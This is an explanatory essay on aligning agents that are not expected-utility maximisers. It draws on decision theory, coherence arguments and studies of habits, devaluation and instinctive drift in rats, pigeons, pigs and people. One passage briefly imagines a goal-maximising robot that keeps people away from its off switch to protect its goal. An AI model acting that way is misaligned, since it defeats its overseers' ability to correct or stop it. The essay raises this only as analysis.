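# Aligning agents that do not maximise expected utility: animals, people and learned systems

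## What is an expected-utility maximiser, and which agents are not one?

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is aligned when it acts as those it serves would want. Much of the theory of how to align agents models them as expected-utility maximisers, an idea from economics and decision theory. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It always takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Alignment is easy to define in this model, because an aligned agent is one whose utility function matches that of its principal, the person or creature whose wishes or interests it should serve.

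Animals, people and trained neural networks often fit this picture badly. They act from habit, feeling, instinct and rules of thumb, and a single utility function that predicts their actions tends to be as long as a list of those actions. We can call such agents "non-rational", provided the word means only that they do not act as expected-utility maximisers. A crow, or a chess master away from the board, may be non-rational in this sense without being stupid or badly adapted.

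### The axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any preferences that satisfy four axioms work as if they were based on numbers. The preferences are between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities of various results (a sure thing is a lottery with one result).

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
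2. Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B for certain.
4. Independence: an agent that prefers one lottery to another keeps that preference when both become part of a larger gamble, with the same chance of the same third prize added to each.

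Any agent that satisfies all four axioms has a utility function such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximises the expectation of some fixed function satisfies the axioms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the idea with a numerical example about holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the traveller a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the gamble is as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

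These three numbers also determine choices the traveller has not yet been offered. Suppose one ticket gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and another gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the second has 0.4, so the traveller takes the second. This arithmetic is valid because independence lets the traveller replace Bangkok, inside the first ticket, with the gamble that is equally good. The first ticket then amounts to a 37.5% chance of Cardiff, which is worse than the second ticket's 40%. Repeating this replacement for every outcome gives the outline of the proof.

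The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4 and the two tickets at 2.5 and 2.6, and the traveller chooses as before. The traveller also does not have to calculate anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines maximising expected utility as a strategy in which the agent assigns values and probabilities and then picks the best action. The theorem guarantees only that the agent's choices are the same as if it had followed that strategy.

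Philosophers dispute whether even an ideally rational agent must satisfy the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many reject completeness as a requirement because they think a reasonable person need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Transitivity also has critics. Someone who compares three cars in pairs, judging one pair by speed, the next by safety and the last by beauty, might prefer the first car to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The usual defence of transitivity is that a clever trader could exploit an agent with circular preferences, but *There are no coherence theorems* disputes what such arguments establish.

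### Why alignment theory adopted the picture

The theorem seemed to describe any capable agent, whatever it was made from. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, where much early writing on alignment appeared, explains the axioms and concludes that anyone who steers the future in a consistent direction must be an expected-utility maximiser. If that is right, a designer can assume that an advanced system will have a utility function, without knowing how the system works inside, and the task is to give it the right one. The right function is one that ranks every lottery in the same order as the principal's function does, since the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary.

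*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how widely the idea of expected-utility maximisation has spread. Engineers who train systems on human judgements commonly assume that a reward or utility function describes what people prefer, and then have the system optimise it. Researchers who worry that a system might learn the wrong goal typically describe the danger as a mismatch between the function it learned and the one its makers intended. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that alignment researchers have often accepted that people don't maximise expected utility, while assuming that sufficiently advanced AI would.

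### A utility function for anything at all

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more fundamental difficulty than doubts about any single axiom, which is that even a robot that only twitches can be described as maximising expected utility. A utility function can be defined over whole histories, meaning complete records of everything the robot perceives and does. If the function gives a history one point for each step at which the robot twitches and nothing for any other step, twitching earns the highest possible score. The same method, which rewards whatever the agent in fact does, works for a thermostat or a machine that always picks the option labelled "A". AI Impacts concludes more generally that coherence, in the sense of obeying the axioms, is consistent with any behaviour.

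The recipe needs a small correction. Suppose two twitches will burn out the robot's motor, but pausing once at the start would let it twitch ten times afterwards. Twitching now earns two points and pausing first earns ten, so pausing first would maximise the function, but the robot never does this. We can fix this by awarding no points at any step after the robot departs from its policy, the rule that maps what it perceives to what it does. Pausing first then earns nothing, and the robot is again a perfect maximiser.

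A robot that just twitches and a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible are both expected-utility maximisers. The second would have reason to protect its motor, store spare parts and keep people away from its off switch. The first does none of this, but it still maximises a utility function that gives the highest utility to whatever it does, including stopping when its motor fails. We therefore can't tell which of these robots an agent resembles just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

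The theorem's four axioms permit this because they restrict how preferences over lotteries fit together, but not what counts as an outcome. In a world without chance, continuity and independence rule out almost nothing, so transitivity is nearly the only restriction left. If outcomes are entire histories, the agent never faces the same choice twice, because its past has changed in the meantime, so its choices cannot contradict each other. The axioms rule out more behaviour if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, since the same snapshot can appear in many choices. But snapshots leave out things that people care about, such as whether a convict had a fair trial before going to prison.

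Economists also know that whether choices count as consistent depends on how the options are described. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) describes someone who chooses an apple over an orange on Monday and the orange over the apple on Tuesday. These choices are inconsistent if the options are the same on both days. But if "an apple on Monday" and "an apple on Tuesday" are different goods, the choices are consistent, and so is almost anything else the person might do.

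### The working definition

A utility function is useful because it is short. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, but a hundred numbers are enough to determine the agent's preferences within every pair and between any lotteries over those outcomes. Shah's function lacks this advantage, because one must already know the policy to write it down. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, accepts that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. It adds that when it is a good idea to model an agent as a maximiser, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it.

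Besides being short, the function must score outcomes, which for alignment means results that an agent could reach by more than one route. "One point per twitch, nothing after the first lapse" is short, but it scores the robot's own movements, so it adds nothing to the simpler prediction that the robot will twitch again. "Win the game" is a function over outcomes for a chess program. Anyone who can work out good moves can use it to predict the program's play in positions that no one has ever listed, and to predict that the program will find another way to win when its opponent blocks the first.

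An agent is non-rational when no compact utility function over outcomes predicts its behaviour well. This is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. For example, the same person may be close to an expected-utility maximiser when playing poker but far from one when cooking.

Berg and Gigerenzer give an example adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A shopper has a long catalogue and little time. The shopper's preferences in direct comparisons are consistent, with item *a* preferred to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *a* to *c*. To save time, the shopper looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue begins with *c* and ends with *b*, the shopper takes *b*, even though *a* is also in the catalogue. If the same items are reordered so that *a* comes first and *c* last, the shopper takes *a*, even though *b* is available. An observer who infers preferences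 from these choices must conclude that the shopper prefers *b* to *a* and also *a* to *b*, so no utility function over the items fits both choices. Adding a penalty for time would predict a quick choice, but not this particular shortcut. The rule "first and last, take the better" predicts every purchase, and for a busy shopper it may work about as well as reading the whole catalogue.

### Three things that "rational" can mean

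The shopper looks irrational to an economist and sensible to almost everybody else, which suggests that "rational" has more than one meaning. The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three. Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or an action rational when sound reasoning produced it. Economists call choices rational when they are consistent with one another, however the agent arrived at them. Biologists call behaviour rational when it serves the animal's fitness, its success in surviving and leaving descendants.

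An animal can pass one of these tests and fail another. Berg and Gigerenzer, commenting on a chapter by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, discuss its example of animals that occasionally feed where they get less energy than they could elsewhere, to check whether conditions have changed. These animals can fail the economist's test because their choices can form a circle, with a second place chosen over a first, a third over the second and the first over the third. They still pass the biologist's test, because the sampling benefits them in a changing environment. Female ruffs, a wading bird, are the opposite case. Economists often require that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer, and female ruffs that choose this way are worse off for it.

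However, Kacelnik and his co-authors define biological rationality as consistent maximisation of fitness, so an animal that is rational in that sense must be consistent in something. The sampling forager's choices are consistent when scored by fitness, because information about its surroundings has value, but inconsistent when scored by energy per meal. Hunger may explain why grey jays appeared to reverse their preferences about hoarding food. Kacelnik and his co-authors suggest that training on menus with a clearly inferior option tends to leave animals with lower energy reserves.

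Kacelnik and his co-authors still measure behaviour against the consistency axioms. Berg and Gigerenzer would give the axioms less weight and study the processes that produce choices, and how well those processes suit their surroundings. The second approach looks more useful for alignment, because a failed consistency test shows that utility maximisation is a poor model of an agent, at least under one description of its options, but we can't predict from it what the agent will do next.

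### Where the behaviour comes from instead

Several processes occur in both animals and people, and some may have counterparts in machines. A Pavlovian response is a built-in reaction, such as approach or pecking, to a cue that predicts something good or bad. A habit is an action that a familiar cue triggers, regardless of what its outcome is now worth. A goal-directed action is one the agent chooses because it expects an outcome it currently values. Experimenters distinguish it from a habit by making the outcome worthless to the agent and seeing whether the action stops. Affect is positive or negative feeling or evaluation that moves an agent toward things or away from them. A learned heuristic is a rule of thumb that the agent has picked up because it usually works.

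Reward, utility and goal are different things, though writers on machine learning often use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably, and use both to mean preference. Suppose a dog has learned to sit for biscuits. The biscuit is the reward, because it strengthened the sitting during training. Getting a biscuit may not be the dog's goal when it sits now, because the command alone may set off the movement. Utility is a set of numbers that an observer assigns so that the dog's choices can be described as maximising something. We can know exactly which reward a trainer used without knowing what goal the animal acquired, or whether it acquired one.

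### Two directions of alignment

A non-rational agent can be either the servant or the principal, and the two cases raise different difficulties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make it possible to separate them by distinguishing two claims that are usually made together. The descriptive claim is that human behaviour roughly maximises a utility function. The normative claim is that designers should build and analyse AI systems as expected-utility maximisers. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right.

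If the claim about machines is false, the problem is to make a non-rational agent serve us. A guide dog is such an agent, and perhaps so is a neural network with many learned responses. It may have no utility function that we could correct to match ours. A trainer has to ask instead which cues trigger which actions, and whether the good behaviour will continue in unfamiliar places.

If the claim about people fails, the problem is to serve a non-rational agent, and even a flawless maximiser would not know what to maximise. It would draw the wrong conclusion from the shopper's purchases about which item the shopper likes best. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes and keeps asking for help to stop has given it two conflicting instructions, and no axiom determines which to obey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when a single person's preferences change over time or conflict between contexts,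 it becomes unclear what alignment with that person means. Anyone who looks after an animal faces the same problem, and cannot ask the animal what it wants.

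## How can a goal be told from a habit?

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing a goal or acting from habit. We can't tell which by watching it press, because both lead to the same behaviour while the rat wants the food. The difference shows when the food loses its value, because a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. This matters for any agent that works for someone else, since a habit can outlast the purpose of the training that produced it.

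### Outcome devaluation

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson used this difference to test hungry rats. The test, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, has three stages.

1. Training: the rat learns that pressing a lever produces food pellets.
2. Devaluation: away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive. One method is to let the rat eat them and then give it lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Another is to let it eat until it wants no more.
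3. Test: the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The test must be unrewarded because otherwise the rat could learn during it. If pellets still came, the rat would press, taste food it now dislikes, and gradually press less. This would happen even if pressing were a pure habit, since bad results weaken habits. When no pellets come, the rat never experiences pressing and the disliked food together. The devaluation can then reduce its pressing only if the rat remembers that the lever produces this food and takes into account that it no longer likes it. Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that yields nothing, so the experimenter also needs a comparison, such as rats whose food kept its value.

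*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an experiment in which Adams used lithium chloride to devalue the food that rats had earned by pressing a lever. Rats that had trained only until they mastered the lever pressed less after the devaluation, while rats that had practised long after mastering it kept working for the food. Extra practice had made pressing less dependent on its reward, even though the rats had repeatedly experienced that pressing produced food.

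Smith and Graybiel note that habits can form without long training on an interval schedule, where the lever delivers food only after a varying length of time has passed. Pressing faster then produces little extra food, so each press is only loosely connected to each pellet. On a ratio schedule, where the lever delivers food after a certain number of presses, pressing faster produces more.

Long training doesn't always make an action habitual. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point to many studies in which extensively trained actions stayed sensitive to the value of their outcomes. In a classic example, rats were trained extensively on two actions that produced two different foods. The experimenters then paired one food with a toxin, and the rats performed the action that had produced that food less often.

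### Contingency degradation

An experimenter can also leave the food unchanged and change whether the action helps to get it. In this test, called contingency degradation, the food becomes at least as likely without the action as with it. A goal-directed animal should then stop acting, while a habitual one should carry on.

The usual measure of whether an action helps is ΔP, the probability of the reward with the action minus its probability without it. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people to press a key for coins. During training, the chance of a reward in any one second was 0.6 if the person pressed and 0 if not, so ΔP was 0.6. During the test, the chance was still 0.6 with a press but rose to 0.9 without one, so ΔP was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second could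 then expect about 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed about 108.

Continued pressing is weak evidence of habit unless ΔP falls below zero. If ΔP drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and pressing has no downside, a person who wants coins should press as often as before. Molinero and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients pressed more than healthy people mainly when ΔP was low but still positive. That study interpreted the extra pressing as a sign of habit, but it was also a good way to collect rewards.

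Contingency degradation and devaluation test slightly different abilities. Rewards keep coming during contingency degradation, so the subject has to notice a new pattern, whereas devaluation requires it to combine two facts it already knows. Molinero and colleagues cite rat studies in which damage to hippocampal structures left animals insensitive to changes in contingency but still sensitive to devaluation.

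### Computed values and cached values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn from reward, has a similar distinction. A model-based learner represents what each action leads to and how much each outcome is worth, and it computes each action's value from these when it has to choose. A model-free learner keeps a single number for each action in each situation, a running estimate of how much reward has followed. This number is called a cached value because the learner stores it without a record of what produced it.

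Suppose pressing a lever delivers a pellet 80% of the time, a pellet is worth 1, and the rat's only other option is to groom, which is worth 0.1. The model-based learner multiplies 0.8 by 1 and gets 0.8 for pressing. The model-free learner starts at 0 and adjusts its estimate after each press:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first pellet raises the value of pressing from 0 to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. After many presses, the value hovers around 0.8. (When rewards lie several steps ahead, the learner also counts the cached value of the best next action, discounted for delay.) Both learners now press the lever, apparently for the same reason.

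An experimenter then pairs the pellets with illness, so that a pellet is worth −1. The model-based learner updates the pellet's value and calculates that pressing the lever is now worth 0.8 × −1 = −0.8, so it grooms instead. The model-free learner has not pressed the lever since the pellets were paired with illness, so its cached value for pressing is still 0.8 and it presses.

The test can't include pellets because they would soon make the two learners behave alike again. With the same numbers, a single bad pellet would lower the cached value to 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.8) = 0.62, and five in a row would lower it to about 0.06, below the value of grooming. If the lever delivers nothing, the cached value shrinks by a tenth with each press and takes twenty presses to fall below 0.1. It would shrink just as fast if the food were still good, so a comparison with a food that kept its value can separate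 this decline from the effect of devaluation.

Caching reduces the computation needed at the time of choice because the learner does the work in advance. A maze with ten forks in a row, each offering two paths, has 1,024 routes. A planner that checked every route would have to do so before setting off, but a model-free learner only compares two stored numbers at each fork. It needs no map of the maze, and in a stable world it eventually makes the same choices as the planner.

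This doesn't yet explain Adams's rats, because a purely model-free learner would ignore devaluation from the first day of training. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, suppose that an animal has both systems and deliberates only when doing so is worth the time. The reward given up by deliberating is the time it takes multiplied by the average rate of reward. For example, an animal that earns 0.2 units of reward per second gives up 0.1 units by thinking for half a second.

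The benefit of deliberating depends on how likely better information is to change the choice. In Keramati and colleagues' model, the habit system stores a range of plausible values for each action. Early in training, the ranges for pressing the lever and for the alternative overlap, so the action that looks best may not be, and deliberation is worthwhile. With practice, the ranges narrow and separate. Once the expected benefit is too small to justify deliberating, the animal acts on its stored values.

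Keramati and colleagues simulated Adams's experiment with 40 training trials in one condition and 240 in the other. After 40 trials, devaluation immediately cut the probability of pressing to 50%, the same as the alternative. After 240 trials, it had no immediate effect. The long-trained agent did adjust later, because the unrewarded test lowered its average rate of reward until it lost little enough by taking time to deliberate that it resumed doing so.

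The account also explains why rats with two equally attractive foods stay goal-directed. The ranges for the two actions never separate, so checking which is better is always worthwhile. The account also fits an old observation that rats in T-shaped mazes pause at the junction and look from one side to the other, and do this less after long practice. However, the model assumes that deliberation gives perfect information about values. Keramati and colleagues accept that this can fail, for instance when someone receives verbal instructions that are not available to the habit system. Most experiments on people rely on such instructions.

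### Five failures in people

For years, only one laboratory experiment had shown people moving from goal to habit through practice. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five attempts to produce this effect, the last two being close replications of Tricomi's experiment.

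| Task | Participants | Amount of training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials for some cues, 160 for others | Some coins now cost points |
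| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days; on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days; on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

In all five experiments people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and longer training did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on the disconnected side and by 2% on the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but people with 96 trials were if anything more flexible than those with 48, which is the opposite of what a growing habit would produce. In each of the other three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did. This is moderate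 evidence, and de Wit and colleagues allow that more training might have produced habits.

The Amsterdam group also ran a harder test, in which each cue stayed on the screen for only 0.8 seconds and people had to respond only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for the preferred one and fewer than 3 times for the other.

The experiments on people differed from Adams's in ways that might matter. His rats had one action and one food, while the people had at least two cues and two outcomes, often in random order. Tricomi's participants also lay in a brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to encourage habits. However, Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment in a scanner and found no effect of training.

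The results also weaken the case for equating habits with model-free learning. de Wit and colleagues cite studies that used a separate decision task to estimate how much each person relied on model-based and model-free learning. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, as the theory predicts. But people's model-free scores were unrelated to whether they persisted after devaluation. So a cached value could produce a lever press that survives devaluation, but we shouldn't assume that one did.

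Molinero and colleagues hoped that contingency degradation would succeed where devaluation had failed. They preregistered three experiments and analysed results from 50, 57 and 147 people. Over three days, each person had 24 training blocks with one cue and 6 with another in the first and third experiments, and similar amounts in the second. When pressing began to reduce the rewards, people slowed their pressing by about the same amount for both cues. In the first experiment, the rate fell from about 0.9 presses per second to 0.38 for the heavily trained cue and 0.36 for the other.

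That experiment gave one hint of a habit. When Molinero and colleagues looked only at each person's first test, people seemed slower to give up the heavily trained response (p = 0.062). The difference disappeared in the third experiment, which was large enough to check this properly.

People may still form habits in these experiments but suppress them. Molinero and colleagues describe studies in which people learned one set of responses thoroughly and then had to use another. Participants made more habitual errors when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. If people form habits but can override them given a second to think, a test without time pressure mostly measures how well they override them.

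### When a goal looks like a habit

Pool and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues repeated it with participants in a scanner. Neither group found that more training had an effect. In both studies, most participants hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, even after only one day of training. They concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice adds little.

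Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned during the test, so they could save it for later. They might also have stopped eating early out of embarrassment, or kept pressing because they were bored. An experimenter would count the pressing as habit in all of these cases.

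Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money. They had 107 students press keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. The experimenters then announced a crisis, after which every further unit of one treasure would reduce the student's earnings. Again, the amount of training made no significant difference to how well people adjusted. A statistical procedure that grouped the students by their behaviour put 71 in a group that responded strongly to the devaluation and 36 in a group that responded less, though most of those 36 still adjusted somewhat. The responsive group included 40 of the 52 students who had trained for three days, compared with 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If practice were building a habit, we would expect a smaller share of the students who trained longer to be in the responsive group.

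The people who persisted also tended to rate the devalued treasure as less unpleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same tendency when they reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. But the correlations were modest (0.32 in the new experiment, 0.20 and 0.28 in the older ones), so weak devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. The researchers also had not planned these analyses in advance, and their planned prediction that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group was wrong.

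The money experiment can also be read another way. A threatened loss leaves less doubt about whether the outcome is still desirable, but it also gives people a stronger reason to restrain a habit. Eder and Dignath argue that whether a habit gives way after devaluation depends on the system that controls the habit. In their own experiment with two lemonades, a picture that people associated with one lemonade made them press more for that drink. After the experimenters spoiled one drink with a bad-tasting additive, its picture lost this effect when people had to drink what they earned after each block. When they could take the drink home instead, the effect vanished at first but returned in the second block. Stronger devaluation may therefore correct a faulty measurement, suppress a real habit, or do both, and we can't tell which from the number of people who stop pressing.

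### Habits in mice

The original animal finding may still be right despite the failures in people. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. They held the mice's heads still, which makes it easier to follow the same brain cells under a microscope over many days. Once the mice had learned to press, they trained for either two or seven days on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds.

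Before each ten-minute unrewarded test, the mice could drink freely for 45 minutes. On one day they drank the flavour they had worked for, and on another the other flavour, to control for being full. Mice with two days of training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other. Mice with seven days of training pressed about equally on both days.

Manusky and colleagues then changed the lever's effect so that a drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. The briefly trained mice pressed less and collected more drinks. The overtrained mice kept pressing, which delayed their rewards, and they were still pressing at high rates the next day in a test with no rewards.

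Manusky and colleagues gave another group of overtrained mice a drug that silenced cells in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to habits. These mice then became sensitive to both changes, much like mice with little training. The same 45 minutes of drinking altered their behaviour once this region was silenced, so they could still tell that the drink had lost its value. Weak devaluation is therefore an unlikely explanation for why overtrained mice persisted without the drug.

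The silencing also helps with an ambiguity in the test that de Wit and colleagues point out. An animal that keeps pressing may have a strong habit or a weak capacity for goal-directed action, and counting presses doesn't show which. Here the habit had evidently been overriding an intact capacity.

It isn't clear why a week of training was enough for mice when three days and thousands of key presses were not enough for people. The schedule can't be the whole reason, because the snack and money experiments also used interval schedules. But the mice had only one lever that gave a reward, and no one had explained the task to them.

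### From a valued outcome to a utility function

When an animal stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, we learn that its pressing depended on the food's current value. Persistence is harder to interpret because the animal may be acting out of habit, may still want the food, or may be checking whether the lever has started delivering food again.

The answer also depends on which outcome the experimenter devalues. Eder and Dignath imagine a man, Tom, who drinks a beer every day after work. He may no longer drink it for the taste, so a bad batch might not stop him at once, but the beer may still be part of his plan for a pleasant evening. His drinking is then habitual with respect to the taste but goal-directed with respect to the evening. Anyone testing a language-model agent this way would also have to choose which outcome to devalue.

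Even an agent that passes every such test may have no utility function over the outcomes. Imagine a rat that chooses pellets over sugar water, sugar water over cheese, and cheese over pellets. If we pair any one of these foods with illness, the rat stops working for it, so its work for each food is goal-directed. But its preferences form a circle, so no assignment of numbers to the three foods can describe them. Conversely, Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function, but it would keep twitching even if the value of everything else changed.

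## Why do instinct and feeling override what an animal was rewarded for?

Reward during training strengthens both goal-directed actions and habits. Animals also do things that no trainer rewarded, and sometimes these replace the trained action while the animal is still hungry for the food it could earn. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) collects cases from the Brelands' business in Arkansas, which trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. The Brelands had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and these failures surprised them.

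### Coins and capsules

For one client's display, the Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. The raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin for food, but it had trouble letting go of the coin once the box was introduced. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse although it earned no reward, and the Brelands abandoned the display.

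Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they did this quickly. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coin on the way, root at it with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. The behaviour grew stronger when the Brelands made the pigs much hungrier, which suggests that too little hunger was not the cause.

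In a third exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop to send a plastic capsule down a slide, then pecked it off the end to a waiting customer. About 20% of the chickens knocked a few capsules off correctly, then started dragging later ones back into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Some did this with more than half of their capsules. The problem began when the capsules came rolling down the slide and almost never arose while they lay still.

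Each replacement behaviour resembles how that species gets food in the wild. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may help to remove a crayfish's shell. Pigs root, and chickens hammer seed pods and insects. The Brelands called this pattern "instinctive drift", meaning that when an animal has a strong instinct close to the trained response, its behaviour gradually moves towards the instinct, even if this delays or prevents the reward.

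This is hard to explain by reward alone. The pigs had performed the task correctly for weeks, so they hadn't failed to learn it. Tossing a coin takes more effort than carrying it, so they weren't saving energy. In another exhibit, over half the chickens scratched at a platform when they had only to stand on it for 12 to 15 seconds. The Brelands allow that this might be "superstition", a useless habit that an animal acquires by repeating whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. But accidents of timing shouldn't produce the same movement in so many chickens.

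The pigs' coin tossing is also hard to explain as trading some food for fun. Hunger makes food more valuable, so a hungrier pig should toss less. To keep this explanation, we would need a utility function in which tossing becomes more valuable as the pig gets hungrier, although it brings no food, and we would only know to write that function after watching the pigs.

The Brelands' paper is a trainers' report with no control groups and few counts, and it describes selected failures from a business that mostly succeeded. It shows that a well-trained animal can drift, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

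### Pigeons that peck away their food

A laboratory procedure with pigeons isolates the same conflict. It grew out of an experiment by Brown and Jenkins, which *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes. A small disc on the wall, called a key, lit up shortly before grain arrived. The grain came whatever the pigeon did, but 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40. The pecking was a Pavlovian response to the light.

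In 1969 Williams and Williams changed only the effect of a peck, which now turned off the light and cancelled the food. A pigeon could get every meal by leaving the key alone. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before, and that only one collected more than 90% of the available food. Psychologists call this procedure negative automaintenance and have obtained similar results with rats and rabbits.

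In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave pigeons a red key, at which pecking cancelled the food, and a white key, at which pecking made no difference. They matched how often food followed the two keys and found that the birds were sensitive to the cancelling rule but kept pecking anyway. Most pigeons had great difficulty not pecking at all, though they could learn where to peck. When Williams and Williams added a second key that lit up at the same time as the food-cancelling key but had no effect on the food, the pigeons pecked mostly at the second key, and they soon switched when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without warning.

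A simple liking for pecking doesn't explain this either, because in another of the Williamses' experiments a lit key attracted pecks only if some food followed it.

Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. Sanabria and colleagues later ran a similar experiment and found much less pecking, about as much as remains when a light no longer predicts food. Their procedure differed slightly in that the key stayed lit for a fixed time even after a peck.

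### An equation for the conflict

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model the pigeon as a learner with two influences on its behaviour. The instrumental influence comes from the consequences of its own actions. The learner keeps a cached value for refraining, *q*(refrain), and one for pecking, *q*(peck). If it had only these, it would refrain with probability

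P(refrain) = σ(μ × [*q*(refrain) − *q*(peck)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability, and μ sets how strongly the learner favours the better action. If food is worth 1, the two values approach 1 and 0. With μ = 5, the learner then refrains with probability σ(5) = 0.993 and misses less than one meal in a hundred.

The Pavlovian influence comes from *v*, the average reward that has followed the light, whatever the pigeon did. The more food the light predicts, the more strongly it pulls the pigeon towards pecking. A number ω between 0 and 1 sets the weight of this pull, and the instrumental values get the remaining weight:

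P(refrain) = σ(μ × [(1 − ω)(*q*(refrain) − *q*(peck)) − ω*v*])

Suppose μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, and the learner has the correct instrumental values of 1 and 0. Food arrives only when it refrains, so in the long run *v* equals P(refrain). The equation becomes P = σ(5 × [0.2 − 0.8P]) = σ(1 − 4P), which gives P ≈ 0.38. The pigeon therefore gets food on about 38% of trials, even though its instrumental values are correct. With ω = 0.2, it would get food on about 95%.

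More practice won't fix this, because success strengthens the pull to peck. After a run of successful trials, *v* might be 0.7, and the chance of refraining falls to σ(1 − 2.8) = 0.14. The pigeon then pecks and loses food until *v* drops to, say, 0.1, which raises the chance of refraining back to σ(1 − 0.4) = 0.65.

The same equation can reproduce the effect of hunger on the Brelands' pigs. The model has no term for hunger, but we can represent it by making food worth 2 instead of 1. Both influences then double, and with ω = 0.8 the equation becomes P = σ(2 − 8P), which gives about 0.34. The hungrier animal does slightly worse. If ω is below two-thirds, making food more valuable improves performance, so the model can also fit the many animals that work better when hungry.

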